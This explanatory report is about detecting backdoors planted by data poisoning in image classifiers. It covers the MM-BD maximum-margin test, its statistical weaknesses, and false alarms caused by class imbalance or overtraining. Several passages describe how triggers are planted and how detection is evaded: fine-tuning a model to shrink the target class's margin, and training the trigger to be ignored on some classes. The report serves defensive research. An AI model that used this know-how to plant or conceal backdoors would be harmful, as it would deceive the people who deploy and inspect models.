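# Telling a planted backdoor from overfitting and natural features in classifiers, and the problem of false detections

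## What a backdoor is, and three explanations for a suspicious classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier put any picture containing a certain pattern into one particular class, whatever else the picture shows. The classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, so ordinary testing does not expose the rule. Researchers have therefore built detectors that search the finished classifier for traces of a backdoor, but the same traces also turn up in classifiers nobody has tampered with.

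Suppose a company downloads a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. (These are the classes of CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, used in much backdoor research.) The classifier gets about 91 of every 100 test pictures right, as its publisher promised. The company then runs a detector that searches, for each class, for the input that puts that class's score furthest ahead of the others. The largest lead it finds is similar for nine classes but several times larger for "truck". Somebody may have planted a backdoor that leads to "truck", but the result could also have an innocent cause.

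### Logits, margins and training

For each picture the classifier computes ten scores, one per class. These are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten. The margin of a class is its own logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the picture $x$, then

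$$\text{margin}_c(x) = g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x).$$

For example, a photograph of a truck might have logits of 8 for "truck", 3 for "car" and 1 for each of the other eight classes. The margin of "truck" is 5, the margin of "car" is −5, and the softmax gives "truck" a probability of 98.6%.

The maximum margin of a class is the largest margin it can reach over all allowed inputs. Any grid of legal pixel values is allowed, even one that looks like static to a person, so the search needs no photographs. The detector in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a backdoor when one class's maximum margin is far larger than the others'.

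Training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its logits. A training program runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. For the truck photograph, the loss is about 0.014. If the "truck" logit rises from 8 to 13, the loss drops to about 0.0001, although the answer was already right. A wider margin on any training picture lowers the loss further, however wide the margin already is. Some growth in margins is therefore normal, and a detector needs a threshold for how much growth to treat as suspicious.

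### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds doctored examples to the training set. Very little doctoring is needed. In one of their CIFAR-10 attacks, Wang and colleagues put a 3×3-pixel patch of noise on 500 pictures, labeled them all as a class that none of them belonged to, and added them to the training data. If that class is "truck", the network is trained on frogs, ships and cats that have nothing in common except the patch and the label, and it learns to classify pictures with the patch as trucks.

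The patch is the trigger. "Truck" is the target class, the class that the trigger makes the model choose. The source classes are the true classes of the doctored pictures. The attack success rate is the share of pictures carrying the trigger that the finished model assigns to the target class. It averaged 99.9% in this experiment. Accuracy on clean pictures averaged 91.6%, the same as for models the team trained without poison.

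The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which demonstrated it on a system that recognises American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

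Gu and colleagues described two ways for a backdoored model to reach a victim. A customer may pay an outside firm to train a model, or may download a trained model from a public repository and adapt it. An attacker who runs the training can poison the data, but can also change the training settings or even write weights by hand. In either case, the customer would naturally check the model's accuracy on their own pictures, and the attacker has built the model to pass that check.

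### What the inspector has to work with

The company's situation in the example is known as the post-training setting. Its inspector has the classifier's weights, and can therefore run it on any input and read every intermediate value. The inspector may also have a few clean pictures of each class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses ten per class, while the maximum margin test needs none. The inspector does not know whether there was an attack or what a trigger would look like.

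Two things that would make the job far easier are missing. One is the training data, where 500 pictures with the same patch and the wrong label might be quite conspicuous. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) says people commonly do without this data because it is private or because the model comes from a third party. Yang and colleagues mention a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see its training data. For old systems, the data may be lost.

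The inspector also lacks a clean model for the same task. With one, the inspector could simply use it in place of the suspect model, as Wang and colleagues point out in *MM-BD*, or use it to learn how large margins normally get. Without one, the inspector can only compare the suspect model's classes with one another. In a ten-class model, this means judging each class against only nine others, which is a small sample. The comparison also assumes that the classes of a clean model are all roughly alike, and many false detections come from that assumption.

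Clean reference models help only if they were trained similarly to the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, used clean models to set a detector's alarm threshold. Two other clean models crossed that threshold because they were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms.

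### Three explanations for a flagged class

"Truck" might stand out because of a planted backdoor, which is what the detector is designed to find. Real trucks vary in colour, angle and lighting, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned picture, so a network can learn to respond extremely strongly to it. A search for the largest margin then tends to find inputs that set off this response. Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of overfitting, in which the network fits a repeated detail of its training data too closely.

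Overfitting, though, can happen without an attacker. In general, a classifier overfits when it matches its training examples very well but does noticeably worse on new ones. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, list three sources of "non-malicious" overfitting: large class imbalance, too little variety in the training set, and training for too long. If the publisher of the downloaded model had ten times as many pictures of trucks as of anything else, the network could have become overconfident about trucks without anyone intending harm.

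How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) accepts that imbalance biases a model towards its largest class, but calls it impractical to train with more than twice as many examples of one class as of the others because accuracy drops so much. This is a fair point for a benchmark like CIFAR-10, where anyone can balance the classes. It is weaker for fraud detection or the diagnosis of rare diseases, two cases Wang and colleagues raise in their overfitting paper, because one class is naturally rare and the developer has to work with imbalanced data.

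A loss of accuracy is a clue that a suspicious classifier is overfitted rather than backdoored. An attacker has to keep the model accurate so that people will use it, while unintentional overfitting usually lowers accuracy noticeably. In the same paper, a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 data scored 93.2% on the test pictures, and one whose most common class had 100 times as many training pictures as its rarest scored 73.4%. To use this clue, an inspector needs enough test pictures and some idea of what a sound model would score.

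The remaining explanation is that nothing is wrong with the classifier. A classifier recognises each class by certain features, its intrinsic features, and these are stronger or more distinctive for some classes than for others. Yang and colleagues note that a class with such features can produce an unusually large detection statistic (the number that a detector computes for each class and tests for outliers) in a model with no backdoor. If every training image of a truck showed the same red truck from the same side, the truck's features would be almost as constant as a planted patch. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues concede that such extreme cases are hard to tell from a planted backdoor, and that ruling them out in general is an open problem.

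Some features that a model learns in training without tampering work like triggers when added to pictures of other classes. Such a model has a natural backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, treats these natural weaknesses in clean models as a primary concern because a detector may mistake them for an attack.

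More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. For example, a model can have a planted backdoor to "truck" and also a "frog" class with very strong intrinsic features. Yang and colleagues describe how the statistic for "frog" then rivals the one for "truck", so neither looks like an outlier and the detector misses the attack. If "frog" stands out much more than "truck", the detector may correctly flag the model but name the wrong class. An inspector therefore has to explain why a particular class stands out, not just judge the model as a whole.

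### Two meanings of "benign overfitting"

In learning theory, the mathematical study of when a trained model will do well on new data, "benign overfitting" means that a model fits noisy training data exactly, wrong labels included, and still predicts new cases well. The phrase does not mean overfitting without an attacker, although security researchers call a model "benign" when no one has attacked it.

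Theoretical work on this began with simple models. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied linear prediction with more parameters than training examples, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. It proved that the solution with the smallest weights can predict almost as well as the best possible rule, provided that the directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction far outnumber the examples. Label errors then spread out over those directions and do little harm. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proved a similar result for two-layer neural networks, even when an adversary has corrupted a fixed fraction of the labels.

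Benign overfitting has limits. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that nearly all the results for neural networks require data with far more dimensions than there are examples. According to *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), practical networks often fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting: noise in the labels raises their error on new data, and more data does not remove the effect, but the predictions remain useful. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) prefer the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies poor performance on new data, which makes "benign overfitting" sound like a contradiction.

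For backdoors, the two meanings of "benign" conflict. The classifier with 500 poisoned pictures has learned 500 wrong labels and still does well on clean test data, which is close to what a learning theorist means by benign. The classifier with badly imbalanced data had no attacker, but it does poorly on new pictures, so a theorist would not call its overfitting benign. To avoid confusion, this report uses "non-malicious overfitting" from here on for any overfitting that happens without an attacker.

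### What a false detection costs

A false detection is a clean model that a detector reports as backdoored. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *MM-BD*, the maximum margin test flagged 4 of 30 clean models. Wang and colleagues expect a user whose classifier is flagged to switch to another if one is available, and otherwise to repair it.

If the company in the example switches, it throws away a sound model, and the replacement may have no better guarantee. The company may also conclude that the publisher, or someone with access to the publisher's data, planted a backdoor. An honest developer may find this serious accusation hard to answer. The obvious defence is to open the training data for inspection, but the developer can't do that if the data are private or lost.

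Repairing a classifier that has no backdoor can make it less accurate. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues applied six backdoor repair methods to clean CIFAR-10 classifiers with an average accuracy of 91.4%. Afterwards, the average was between 87.5% and 90.6%, depending on the method. That means about 80 to 390 more mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures.

A wrong diagnosis can also leave the real fault in place. One of the six methods limits the signals inside the network while keeping its logits on clean pictures steady. It assumes that a backdoor doesn't change those logits, but imbalanced training data distorts them. On the classifier with the 100-to-1 imbalance, this method lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%. A version designed for non-malicious overfitting, which lets the logits change, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

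## How the maximum margin test works

MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection) is the detector that singled out "truck" in the opening example. Wang and colleagues designed it to catch backdoors whatever the trigger looks like. Many older detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, so their designers had to guess its form in advance, such as a small patch or a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. MM-BD uses only the maximum margins and doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

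### Searching for the largest margin

The search for one class uses gradient ascent, starting from an image of random pixel values. The program calculates how the margin would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the margin. If a pixel leaves the legal range, the program moves it back to the nearest legal value. The search stops when a step changes the margin by less than one part in 100,000.

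Gradient ascent can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so Wang and colleagues start it from 30 different random pictures and use the largest margin they find as the class's detection statistic. This is an estimate, since all 30 runs may miss the highest peak. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the whole procedure took about 27 seconds on one graphics card. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for a small patch, took about 308 seconds.

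The test maximises a class's margin rather than its logit alone, because maximising the logit alone can cause false detections. Wang and colleagues tried the logit alone on a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they maximised the "plunger" logit, the "drumstick" logit rose almost as high, presumably because the two objects look alike, so "plunger" had a small margin. Many classes had a lookalike of this kind, so a class without one had a comparatively large margin and could be mistaken for a backdoor target. Maximising the margin directly pushes the search towards inputs that score higher for "plunger" than for "drumstick", and most classes then reach a fairly large margin.

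### Why a trigger should widen the margin

The hypothesis behind the test is based on the difference between a constant trigger and varied natural features. A poisoned picture of a frog still shows a frog, so to classify it as a truck, the network has to let the patch outweigh all the frog's features. Wang and colleagues argue that training does this by making the trigger raise the target class's logit and lower the logits of the other classes, both of which widen the margin.

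They illustrate the suppression with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a backdoor to "deer", triggered by changing a single pixel. They searched for inputs that maximised the "deer" logit alone, in this classifier and in a clean one. The search did not push the other nine logits down, yet these ended up much lower in the backdoored classifier. This compares only two models, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it, but it does explain why a margin can expose an attack that a logit would miss.

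Wang and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment. They generated points on a plane in three classes, with 500 training points per class, and scattered each class over many small clusters to imitate the variety of natural features. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3 and trained a small network on each set. Both networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly. The backdoor worked on 92% of triggered points in the network trained with 10 poisoned points and on 99% in the other. In both networks, class 3 had a far larger maximum margin than the other two classes, and the gap was more obvious with 100 poisoned points.

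It may seem odd that ten points among 1,500 can have such an effect. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical account. They study a very small model with two classes, whose output is

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second responds to one feature of the input, in direction $u$, with strength $\beta$. An attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a small fraction $\pi$ of one class and labels those examples as the other class.

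With no poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero. With poison, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the squared term becomes a trigger detector. A triggered input has a feature value of about $\alpha$, which the model squares, so the detector shifts the output in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. In a purely linear model, the shift is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the model with the learned feature. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% of the time without it. Clean accuracy barely changed in either case.

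This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that training can build a strong response to a trigger from very few examples. It is weaker evidence for the other half, because Seddik and Seddik calculate what happens on triggered inputs and do not compare the maximum margins of different classes. A squared feature also doesn't help the model classify their clean data, so $\beta$ is exactly zero without poison. Real photographs, however, contain many useful features, and a network may also respond very strongly to some of them.

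### The argument for a linear classifier

Wang and colleagues back up the hypothesis with a short derivation. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, $g_c(x) = w_c\cdot x$, and training has gone well enough that every training example has a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. The attacker takes an example $x_s$ of source class $s$, adds the trigger $v$, and labels the result as target class $t$. The poisoned example is in the training set, so

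$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + v) \ge \tau.$$

The clean original is there too, with its correct label:

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $x_s$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead of at least $\tau$ and then build a lead of at least $\tau$ for the target class, while an ordinary example only needs a lead of $\tau$.

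For example, suppose an input has three features, each between 0 and 1, and there are two classes. The source class has weights (1, 0, 0) and the target class has weights (0, 1, 2). The trigger is (0, 0, 1), and $\tau$ is 1.

| Input | Features | Source logit | Target logit | Margin of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source example | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean target example | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
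| Source example with trigger | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trigger alone | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Best input for the target class | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All three training examples have a margin of exactly 1 for their labels. The trigger contributes 2, as the inequality requires, and the target class's own feature contributes 1, so the target class reaches a maximum margin of 3. The source class reaches at most 1, at the input (1, 0, 0). A search with no information about the attack would still find that the target class's maximum margin is three times the source class's.

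The algebra, however, is the same whether the feature is planted or natural. Let the source class be horses, the target class zebras and the third feature stripes. The input (1, 0, 1), a horse's outline with stripes, is now a real photograph of a zebra with the correct label. The inequality still holds, and the maximum margins are still 3 and 1. Any natural feature that turns an example of one class into an example of another has the same effect as a trigger here.

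The derivation also gives only a lower bound, which does not settle which class has the largest maximum margin. For example, we can add a fourth feature and a third class, "frog", with weights (0, 0, 0, 5). A typical frog is (0, 0, 0, 1). The source and target classes give the new feature zero weight, and the attacker still poisons only source examples. Every training example has a margin of at least 1, so the derivation applies, and the trigger still contributes 2. But "frog" reaches a maximum margin of 5, while the target class reaches only 3. A test that picks the class with the largest maximum margin would wrongly identify "frog" as the backdoor's target.

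The result changes if the attacker also puts the trigger on frogs. A frog with the trigger is (0, 0, 1, 1), and its "frog" logit is 5. The target class needs a logit of at least 6 on this input, so its weight on the trigger must rise from 2 to 6. Its maximum margin becomes 7, above the frog class's 5. In a linear model, a trigger can be weak if it only has to work on a single source class, but one that has to work on every class must overcome the most confident of them. If real networks behave similarly, MM-BD should find backdoors with many source classes more easily than backdoors with one, and the detection rates below show that it does.

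A smaller gap is that a margin is a lead over every other class, while the inequality compares the target only with the source. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the target class's maximum margin is at least $2\tau$ follows if every other class is a source and the trigger alone is an allowed input. Real networks are also nonlinear, so a trigger's effect can't simply be separated from the picture under it. The derivation makes the hypothesis plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

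### From ten margins to one p-value

The search produces one number per class, and the inspector has to decide whether the largest is suspiciously large. Wang and colleagues set the largest aside and fit a null distribution to the rest. They use a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers with a longer tail on the right. If $K$ is the number of classes, $r_{\max}$ the largest statistic and $H_0(r)$ the probability that a draw from the null distribution is at most $r$, the p-value is

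$$\text{pv} = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

MM-BD reports a backdoor if this is below 0.05, and names the class with the largest statistic as the target.

The exponent corrects for always testing the most extreme class. If an inspector picked a class in advance, the 95th percentile of the null distribution would be a sensible limit. But the chance that nine independent draws all stay below it is $0.95^9$, or 63%, so this limit would falsely flag 37% of clean sets of nine. With ten classes, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if $H_0(r_{\max})$ exceeds $0.95^{1/9} = 0.9943$, which means the largest margin must exceed the 99.43rd percentile.

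The inspector has only nine numbers from which to estimate that percentile. That is enough to estimate the middle of a distribution reasonably well, but far too few to estimate its far tail, so the limit depends heavily on the type of curve assumed. Suppose the maximum margins of the downloaded classifier's nine other classes average 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Under a Gamma distribution with that average and spread, "truck" is suspicious if its maximum margin is above about 15.8. Under an exponential distribution, which has a much heavier tail and is determined by its average alone, the limit is about 51.7.

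Both curves are in use. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in an AI contest, describes a detector that also sets aside the highest class score and fits a distribution to the rest. Its designers tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones. They set the p-value threshold at 0.08. This is a practical way to tune a detector when labelled models are available, but a threshold chosen this way no longer gives the false alarm rate, as a p-value threshold normally would.

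The choice between $K$ and $K-1$ as the exponent matters less. For a maximum over $K$ classes with a known null distribution, $K$ is exact, and with ten classes, using $K-1$ instead would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 5.5%. *L-RED* (2020), which describes an earlier detector with an otherwise similar test, uses $K$. The exponent $K-1$ makes sense in the test described in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which has a statistic for every pair of source and target classes and holds out the $K-1$ statistics of one target class at a time.

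Leaving the largest value out of the fit also causes trouble. Excluding it makes sense if it comes from a backdoor, because it would distort the null distribution. In a clean model, though, the largest value belongs to the distribution, and the fitted curve is too narrow without it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) warn against this in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. Their detector, the model for MM-BD's outlier test, fits the distribution on the condition that the remaining values all lie below the ones left out, which allows for higher clean values. Wang and colleagues describe their own fit only as using all the statistics except the largest.

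Suppose the ten maximum margins of a clean classifier are independent draws from an exponential distribution, and an inspector fits an exponential to the lowest nine without any correction. The test then raises an alarm for about 17% of clean classifiers, when the nominal rate is 5%. A Gamma fit to real margins would give a different figure, but a threshold of 0.05 doesn't guarantee 5% false alarms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can be off when the null distribution is fitted to so few statistics.

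### The assumption that clean classes are interchangeable

Even with a perfect fit, the p-value assumes that the maximum margins of a clean classifier are independent draws from a single distribution. No class would then be more likely than another to have the largest margin, and a very large margin would be rare. If "truck" naturally tends to have a larger margin than "cat", the p-value no longer gives the chance of a false alarm. A small p-value then indicates that "truck" differs from the other classes, which may have nothing to do with an attack.

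The assumption that classes are interchangeable is doubtful. Six of the CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles, so some classes have more close relatives than others. TinyImageNet's plunger and drumstick classes show how much a relative can matter, at least when the search maximises the logit. Uneven training data and unusually distinctive features can also set one class apart. Ten numbers from a single model are too few to test the assumption.

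Xiang and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their detector looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier mistake most pictures of one class for another. If the classifier already confuses two classes, a small change is enough, and the pair can look like an attack. They therefore measured the existing confusion on clean pictures and corrected for it. One of MM-BD's main advantages is that it uses no clean pictures, but this also means it cannot make the same correction.

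The test also assumes that at most one class is a target. If an attacker plants two backdoors with different targets, the test sets aside only one of the two large statistics. The other stays among the values treated as clean, which widens the null distribution and makes the attack harder to detect. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) describes a related bias in a test that computes a statistic for each pair of classes, since one backdoor with several source classes can produce several extreme values.

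When every class is a target, the inspector has no clean statistics to compare with, and Wang and colleagues call the outlier test ill-posed. They trained ten such classifiers and compared their maximum margins with those of ten clean ones. The two groups separated almost perfectly. The margins could therefore reveal the backdoors, but only with a threshold based on clean classifiers, which the inspector normally lacks.

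### How many backdoors the test finds

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of trigger. The chessboard pattern changes pixel values across the whole picture by too little to see. The single-pixel trigger brightens one pixel. The noise patch is the one described earlier, the one-colour patch is the same size, and the blended patch mixes a faint square of noise into the picture. For each kind, they trained 30 models with a single source class and 30 with all nine other classes as sources. A detection counted only if the test also named the right target class.

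Yang and colleagues later repeated the test under harder conditions. They tried to use the least poison that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%. They trained ten models per attack and ran the detector five times on each. The table shows their results for attacks with a single source class, with their poisoning rates converted to approximate numbers of pictures.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures, original test | Found, one source class | Found, nine source classes | Poisoned pictures, retest | Found in retest, one source class |
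|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 2,000 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 100 | 32% |
| Single pixel | 1,000 | 83.3% | 100% | 1,500 | 68% |
| Noise patch | 500 | 90.0% | 100% | 50 | 66% |
| One-colour patch | 500 | 76.7% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 86.7% | 100% | 1,000 | 52% |

In the original results, MM-BD performed well and fairly evenly across triggers, with a detection rate that never fell below 76.7%. Neural Cleanse, by comparison, found 96.7% of the noise patches with nine source classes but only 33.3% of the blended ones. For every trigger, MM-BD did better with nine source classes than with one, as the linear example suggested it would.

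The retest found lower detection rates, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small amounts of poison. This is a natural explanation for the chessboard pattern and the noise patch, but it doesn't fit the blended patch or the single pixel. The retest used about as many blended pictures as the original test, yet the detection rate fell from 86.7% to 52%. It used more single-pixel pictures, and that rate still fell from 83.3% to 68%. Yang and colleagues trained their models for 100 passes through the data where Wang and colleagues used 60, and the backdoor with the blended patch was somewhat weaker. Ten models per attack is also a small sample. Whatever the reason, the detection rate evidently depends on more than the type of trigger and the amount of poison.

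Yang and colleagues also report attacks with nine source classes, where MM-BD found between 82% and 100% of the backdoors for the same four triggers. These figures are hard to use as evidence about small amounts of poison, because the average attack success rates and clean accuracies match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places for all four triggers, although the stated amounts of poison differ. The two teams overlap and may have used some of the same models.

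In other experiments, detection did improve with more poison. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the data this way, the trigger worked on 11% of test pictures and MM-BD found one of ten backdoors. At 6% poison, the trigger worked on 88% and MM-BD found eight. At 25%, it worked on 94% and MM-BD found all ten.

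A backdoor can work very well, however, without producing an outlying margin. One attack in the retest, Bpp, uses a slight reduction in the picture's range of colours as its trigger. With 1% poison it succeeded on 99.6% of test pictures, and MM-BD missed it in all 50 trials. When Yang and colleagues raised the poison to 10%, the test detected it 66% of the time. The 1% result counts against the claim in *MM-BD* that any attack with a sufficiently high success rate produces a large margin. It seems that a network can learn to misclassify almost every picture containing a trigger without responding to the trigger much more strongly than to its ordinary features.

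An attacker can also train the network to ignore the trigger on some classes. Yang and colleagues added the trigger to pictures of the source class, which they gave the false label, and to an equal number of pictures of other classes, which kept their correct labels. The network then had to learn to classify a frog with the trigger as a truck, but still classify a ship with the trigger as a ship. MM-BD's detection rate fell from 66% to 40% for the noise patch, from 68% to 20% for the single pixel, from 52% to 12% for the blended patch, and from 32% to zero for the chessboard pattern. The likely reason is that the trigger can't suppress the "ship" logit very far if the network must still recognize ships that carry it, so the target class gets less of a lead.

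MM-BD's performance also depends on the type of network. In the retest, it found only 42% of noise-patch backdoors in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier. *ArcGen* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, tested MM-BD on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Depending on the network's architecture, the probability that MM-BD gave a backdoored model a more suspicious score than a clean one ranged from 0.47 to 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

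Finally, an attacker who controls the training, such as a model's publisher, can train the model to evade the test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model to shrink the target class's maximum margin and enlarge those of the other classes. The backdoor still worked on 96% of triggered pictures, and clean accuracy was 88.8%, about three points below normal. MM-BD gave this model a p-value of 0.34. One pass through the data took almost 11 hours during fine-tuning, compared with 35 minutes for the whole of ordinary training. Someone who can only slip pictures into a training set could not carry out this attack.

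## Large margins from class imbalance and overtraining

A clean classifier can also have one margin that is far too large, even when nobody is trying to fool the test. This can happen if its publisher trained it on many more pictures of trucks than of anything else, or trained it for too long.

### The shift towards the common class

A network that minimises cross-entropy learns how common each class is in the training set, along with the features of each class. If a blurred picture could equally well show a truck or a frog, the best estimate of the probability that it shows a truck is 50% when the training set has as many frogs as trucks, and 91% when it has ten trucks for every frog.

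Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let $n_c$ be the number of training pictures of class $c$, and $P(x\mid c)$ the probability of picture $x$ among pictures of that class. If the network's probabilities are correct for its training data, then

$$g_{\text{truck}}(x) - g_{\text{frog}}(x) = \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{truck})}{P(x\mid \text{frog})} + \ln\frac{n_{\text{truck}}}{n_{\text{frog}}}.$$

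The last term depends only on how many pictures each class has. It is 2.3 if trucks outnumber frogs by 10 to 1 and 4.6 if the ratio is 100 to 1. In *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) cancel this term by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit.

If every other class has the same number of pictures, a 10 to 1 imbalance raises the maximum margin of "truck" by 2.3. The other maximum margins fall by at most 2.3, and only where "truck" is the closest rival. A rise of 2.3 may not cause an alarm. In the earlier example, the other nine margins averaged 10 and the limit was 15.8. If the margin of "truck" would otherwise follow the same curve as the rest, its chance of passing that limit rises from 0.6% to 5% with a 10 to 1 imbalance, and to 26% with 100 to 1.

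The formula assumes that the network's probabilities match the training data, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Real networks may not satisfy it, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates a model's bias from its own predictions instead of from the class counts. The search in MM-BD may also end at an image that looks like static. The network has learned nothing about how often such images show trucks, so its logits for them need not follow the formula.

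A backdoor can also cause a constant shift. Each logit usually includes a bias, a number that the last layer adds for every input. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, one network with a blended trigger learned its backdoor partly by giving the target class the largest bias. An inspector who looked only at the biases could mistake this for an effect of class imbalance.

### Why margins keep growing

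With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a training image with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training image right, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it. The same is true of any network large enough to fit its whole training set, as most modern image classifiers are.

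The margin $m$ grows more slowly as training continues, because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$. In the simplest case, with one weight and one example, the margin grows with the logarithm of the training time, so training five times as long adds about 1.6 to the margin.

As the weights grow, so do the margins, and a constant shift to the logits matters less. For example, a shift of 2.3 is large next to margins of 5 but small next to margins of 50. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, point out that a fixed logit correction used during training eventually becomes negligible for this reason. Kini (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proves for linear classifiers that corrections must multiply the logits, not just add to them, if training continues after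 the classifier fits all its data.

However, overtraining can cause a false detection only if it enlarges the maximum margin of one class more than those of the others. If all ten maximum margins double, the Gamma curve fitted to nine of them stretches by the same factor, and the p-value does not change. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored classifiers with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training picture and adds noise to each update. The margins of all classes shrank considerably, but the test still detected all five backdoors, which fits this reasoning.

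### How imbalance makes the growth uneven

Mor and Carmon's analysis shows how this can happen. They study linear classifiers on data with very many dimensions, where gradient descent can fit every training example. As training goes on, the classifier approaches the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a lead of at least 1. (Theorists call this the maximum-margin separator. The name refers to margins on training examples, not to the maximum over all inputs that MM-BD looks for.)

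In the limit of very many dimensions, and without biases, the weights of class $y$ take a simple form. If $S_y$ is the sum of all training examples of class $y$ and there are $K$ classes, then

$$w_y = S_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} S_k.$$

The examples in this limit are almost unrelated to one another, so the length of $S_y$ grows with the square root of the number of examples. With ten times as many trucks, the sum for "truck" is about 3.2 times as long. The average on the right of the formula includes this sum, so the trucks affect the weights of every rare class. With ten classes and a 10 to 1 imbalance, the trucks' part of the "frog" weights is about a third as long as the frogs' own part. At 100 to 1, the trucks' part is slightly longer than the frogs', and the weights reflect the particular trucks in the training set more than they reflect frogs.

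The table below applies these formulas to ten classes, nine of them equally rare. The allowed inputs are all those of a fixed length. In the last column, the rare class's signal is strong enough that the error is 1.7% when the data are balanced.

| Trucks per picture of each other class | Log-frequency shift | Maximum margin of "truck" relative to another class | Chance that a rare example scores higher as "truck" than as its own class |
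|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 38% |

The effect now multiplies the maximum margin, so it does not fade as the weights grow. Overtraining can make the problem worse by bringing the network closer to the limit of large weights. The exact multiples should not be applied to a real classifier, because real photographs of trucks have a lot in common. Mor and Carmon's predictions about accuracy held fairly well for a simple classifier on features extracted from CIFAR-10 pictures, but only partly when they fine-tuned a whole network.

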